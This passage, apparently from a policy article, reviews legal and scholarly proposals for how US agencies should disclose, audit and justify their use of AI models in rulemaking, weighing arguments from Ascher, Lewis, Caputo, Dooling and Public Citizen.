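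They also warn against comparing AI with an ideal that agencies rarely meet. Agencies already pay contractors to read and summarise comments, and they usually settle most of a rule before the public sees it. Judges are also reluctant to examine officials' private reasoning. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, told a panel that a court may find it hard to trace how an advanced AI system reached its result, Government Executive reports. But a court can often judge an agency's stated reasons without tracing how the AI reached its result. For example, EPA would probably still have lost the case about the model that treated a solid as a gas if an AI had written the model.

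This argument is convincing when the dispute is about an agency's reasoning, which anyone can read, but less convincing when it is about evidence. If an LLM left out ten studies of infants, the final rule could be clear, consistent and wrong, and a judge couldn't tell. A tired employee could also have missed those studies, but the agency can ask an employee what happened, while an LLM's later explanation of its own choices may not be accurate.

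AI also makes it much easier to produce an explanation that looks thorough. When a person had to write 200 pages of reasons, the pages were some evidence that someone had thought about the problem. Tara Aida, quoted by Public Citizen, warns that the law on public comments may miss its purpose if it treats writing as a sign of intellectual engagement.

Jones and Ünel think agencies should disclose which model they used, at what stage, with what inputs and how staff reviewed the results, and should invite comments on those choices. They also think an agency is in a stronger position when officials choose from three options, after the AI has set out the advantages and disadvantages of each, than when they simply adopt the only option it proposes. However, the choice would be less meaningful than it looked if the AI wrote all three assessments from the same flawed summary.

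### Proposals for stricter rules

Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that existing law requires more. When an agency relies on a computer model, courts make it explain the model's assumptions and methods and defend any part that someone challenges. They would apply the same duty to LLMs. For the solvent summary, EPA would have to explain how it chose the LLM, what instructions it gave, how it validated the results and why it considers them reliable.

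They also think the Act requires people to take a real part in the decision. They doubt that the 12 minutes of human review DOGE suggested for a proposal to repeal a rule would be enough, but admit that such extreme cases may never arise. EPA, for example, plans to have AI help sort public comments but says people will supervise the whole process. The comparison with computer models seems sound if the LLM selected or interpreted the evidence, but it would be excessive if an employee only used the LLM to correct grammar.

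In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher also suggests asking the agency for the facts during the comment period. His organisation did this when the federal personnel office proposed a rule on the status of some career employees. It asked whether the office had used AI and, if so, which product, how the office had chosen and bought it, what prompts staff gave it, what it produced and how they checked the results. Ascher accepts that the Act may not require disclosure of every use, but thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes a legal argument for disclosure.

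Asking an agency directly about its use of AI improves a challenger's position, though it won't force an unwilling agency to answer fully. If nobody asks, the agency loses nothing by keeping quiet. Once someone has asked, it must disclose the use, explain its refusal or risk making a false statement in the rulemaking record. The answer will be of limited use if the agency has already deleted the prompts.

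An agency could also write some of what it needs into its contract with the vendor, such as the right to publish prompts and outputs, notice before the vendor changes or withdraws a version, and permission for outsiders to test the model. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that procurement law favours quick commercial purchases, often without a thorough check of transparency, while agencies are expected to account for their decisions under rulemaking law. Negotiating these terms before the purchase would be cheaper than doing so during a lawsuit. But a contract can't make a vendor explain why its model rejected a particular study if the vendor doesn't know.

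Caputo proposes that courts rely more on tests of the AI tool. An agency would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the rulemaking record, covering each AI system's purpose, versions, evaluation and monitoring. A large enough change to a system would count as a change to the rule it applies, and so would require a new public procedure. Courts would defer less to an agency's expertise and instead check whether the agency had audited its AI against set standards. Agencies could often reuse one audit for many decisions.

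An audit is attractive because a judge can check whether it took place more easily than whether 190 summaries are right. But a good general score could hide poor performance on the kind of evidence in the case. An LLM that passed an audit on medical trials might still do badly on rat studies, so courts would have to ask what the auditors had tested it on. Someone would also have to write the standards, and there is still no agreed pass mark even for screening abstracts.

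Dooling argues in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that officials who have a legal duty to give reasons may not hand the writing to machines, contractors or lobbyists, because people often discover that an argument doesn't work only when they try to write it down. She thinks editing someone else's draft isn't enough, since a busy editor tends to accept its framing. This is a good argument for having people explain in writing why EPA chose one limit over another. It is a weaker argument for having them compile a table of doses from 190 papers, where the important thing is whether the numbers match the papers.

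Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in agency rulemaking. Skerry (2026), in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, argues on its behalf that people would have to verify every source an AI relied on and look for what it had missed, which would probably take longer than having experts compile the evidence. Because agencies already use AI, Public Citizen also supports measures to limit the harm, including full human verification of anything an AI writes.

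The point about verification is right for some tasks, and Ascher makes a similar one. But Skerry compares AI to predictive text on a phone, which poorly describes systems that can rerun a published analysis and find errors in its equations. In the best recent tests, AI also found relevant studies that human reviewers had missed, so a complete ban could leave a rule with weaker evidence. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because an official could paste 20 papers into a private chatbot account and copy the summary into a draft, with no record in the agency's files of where it came from.
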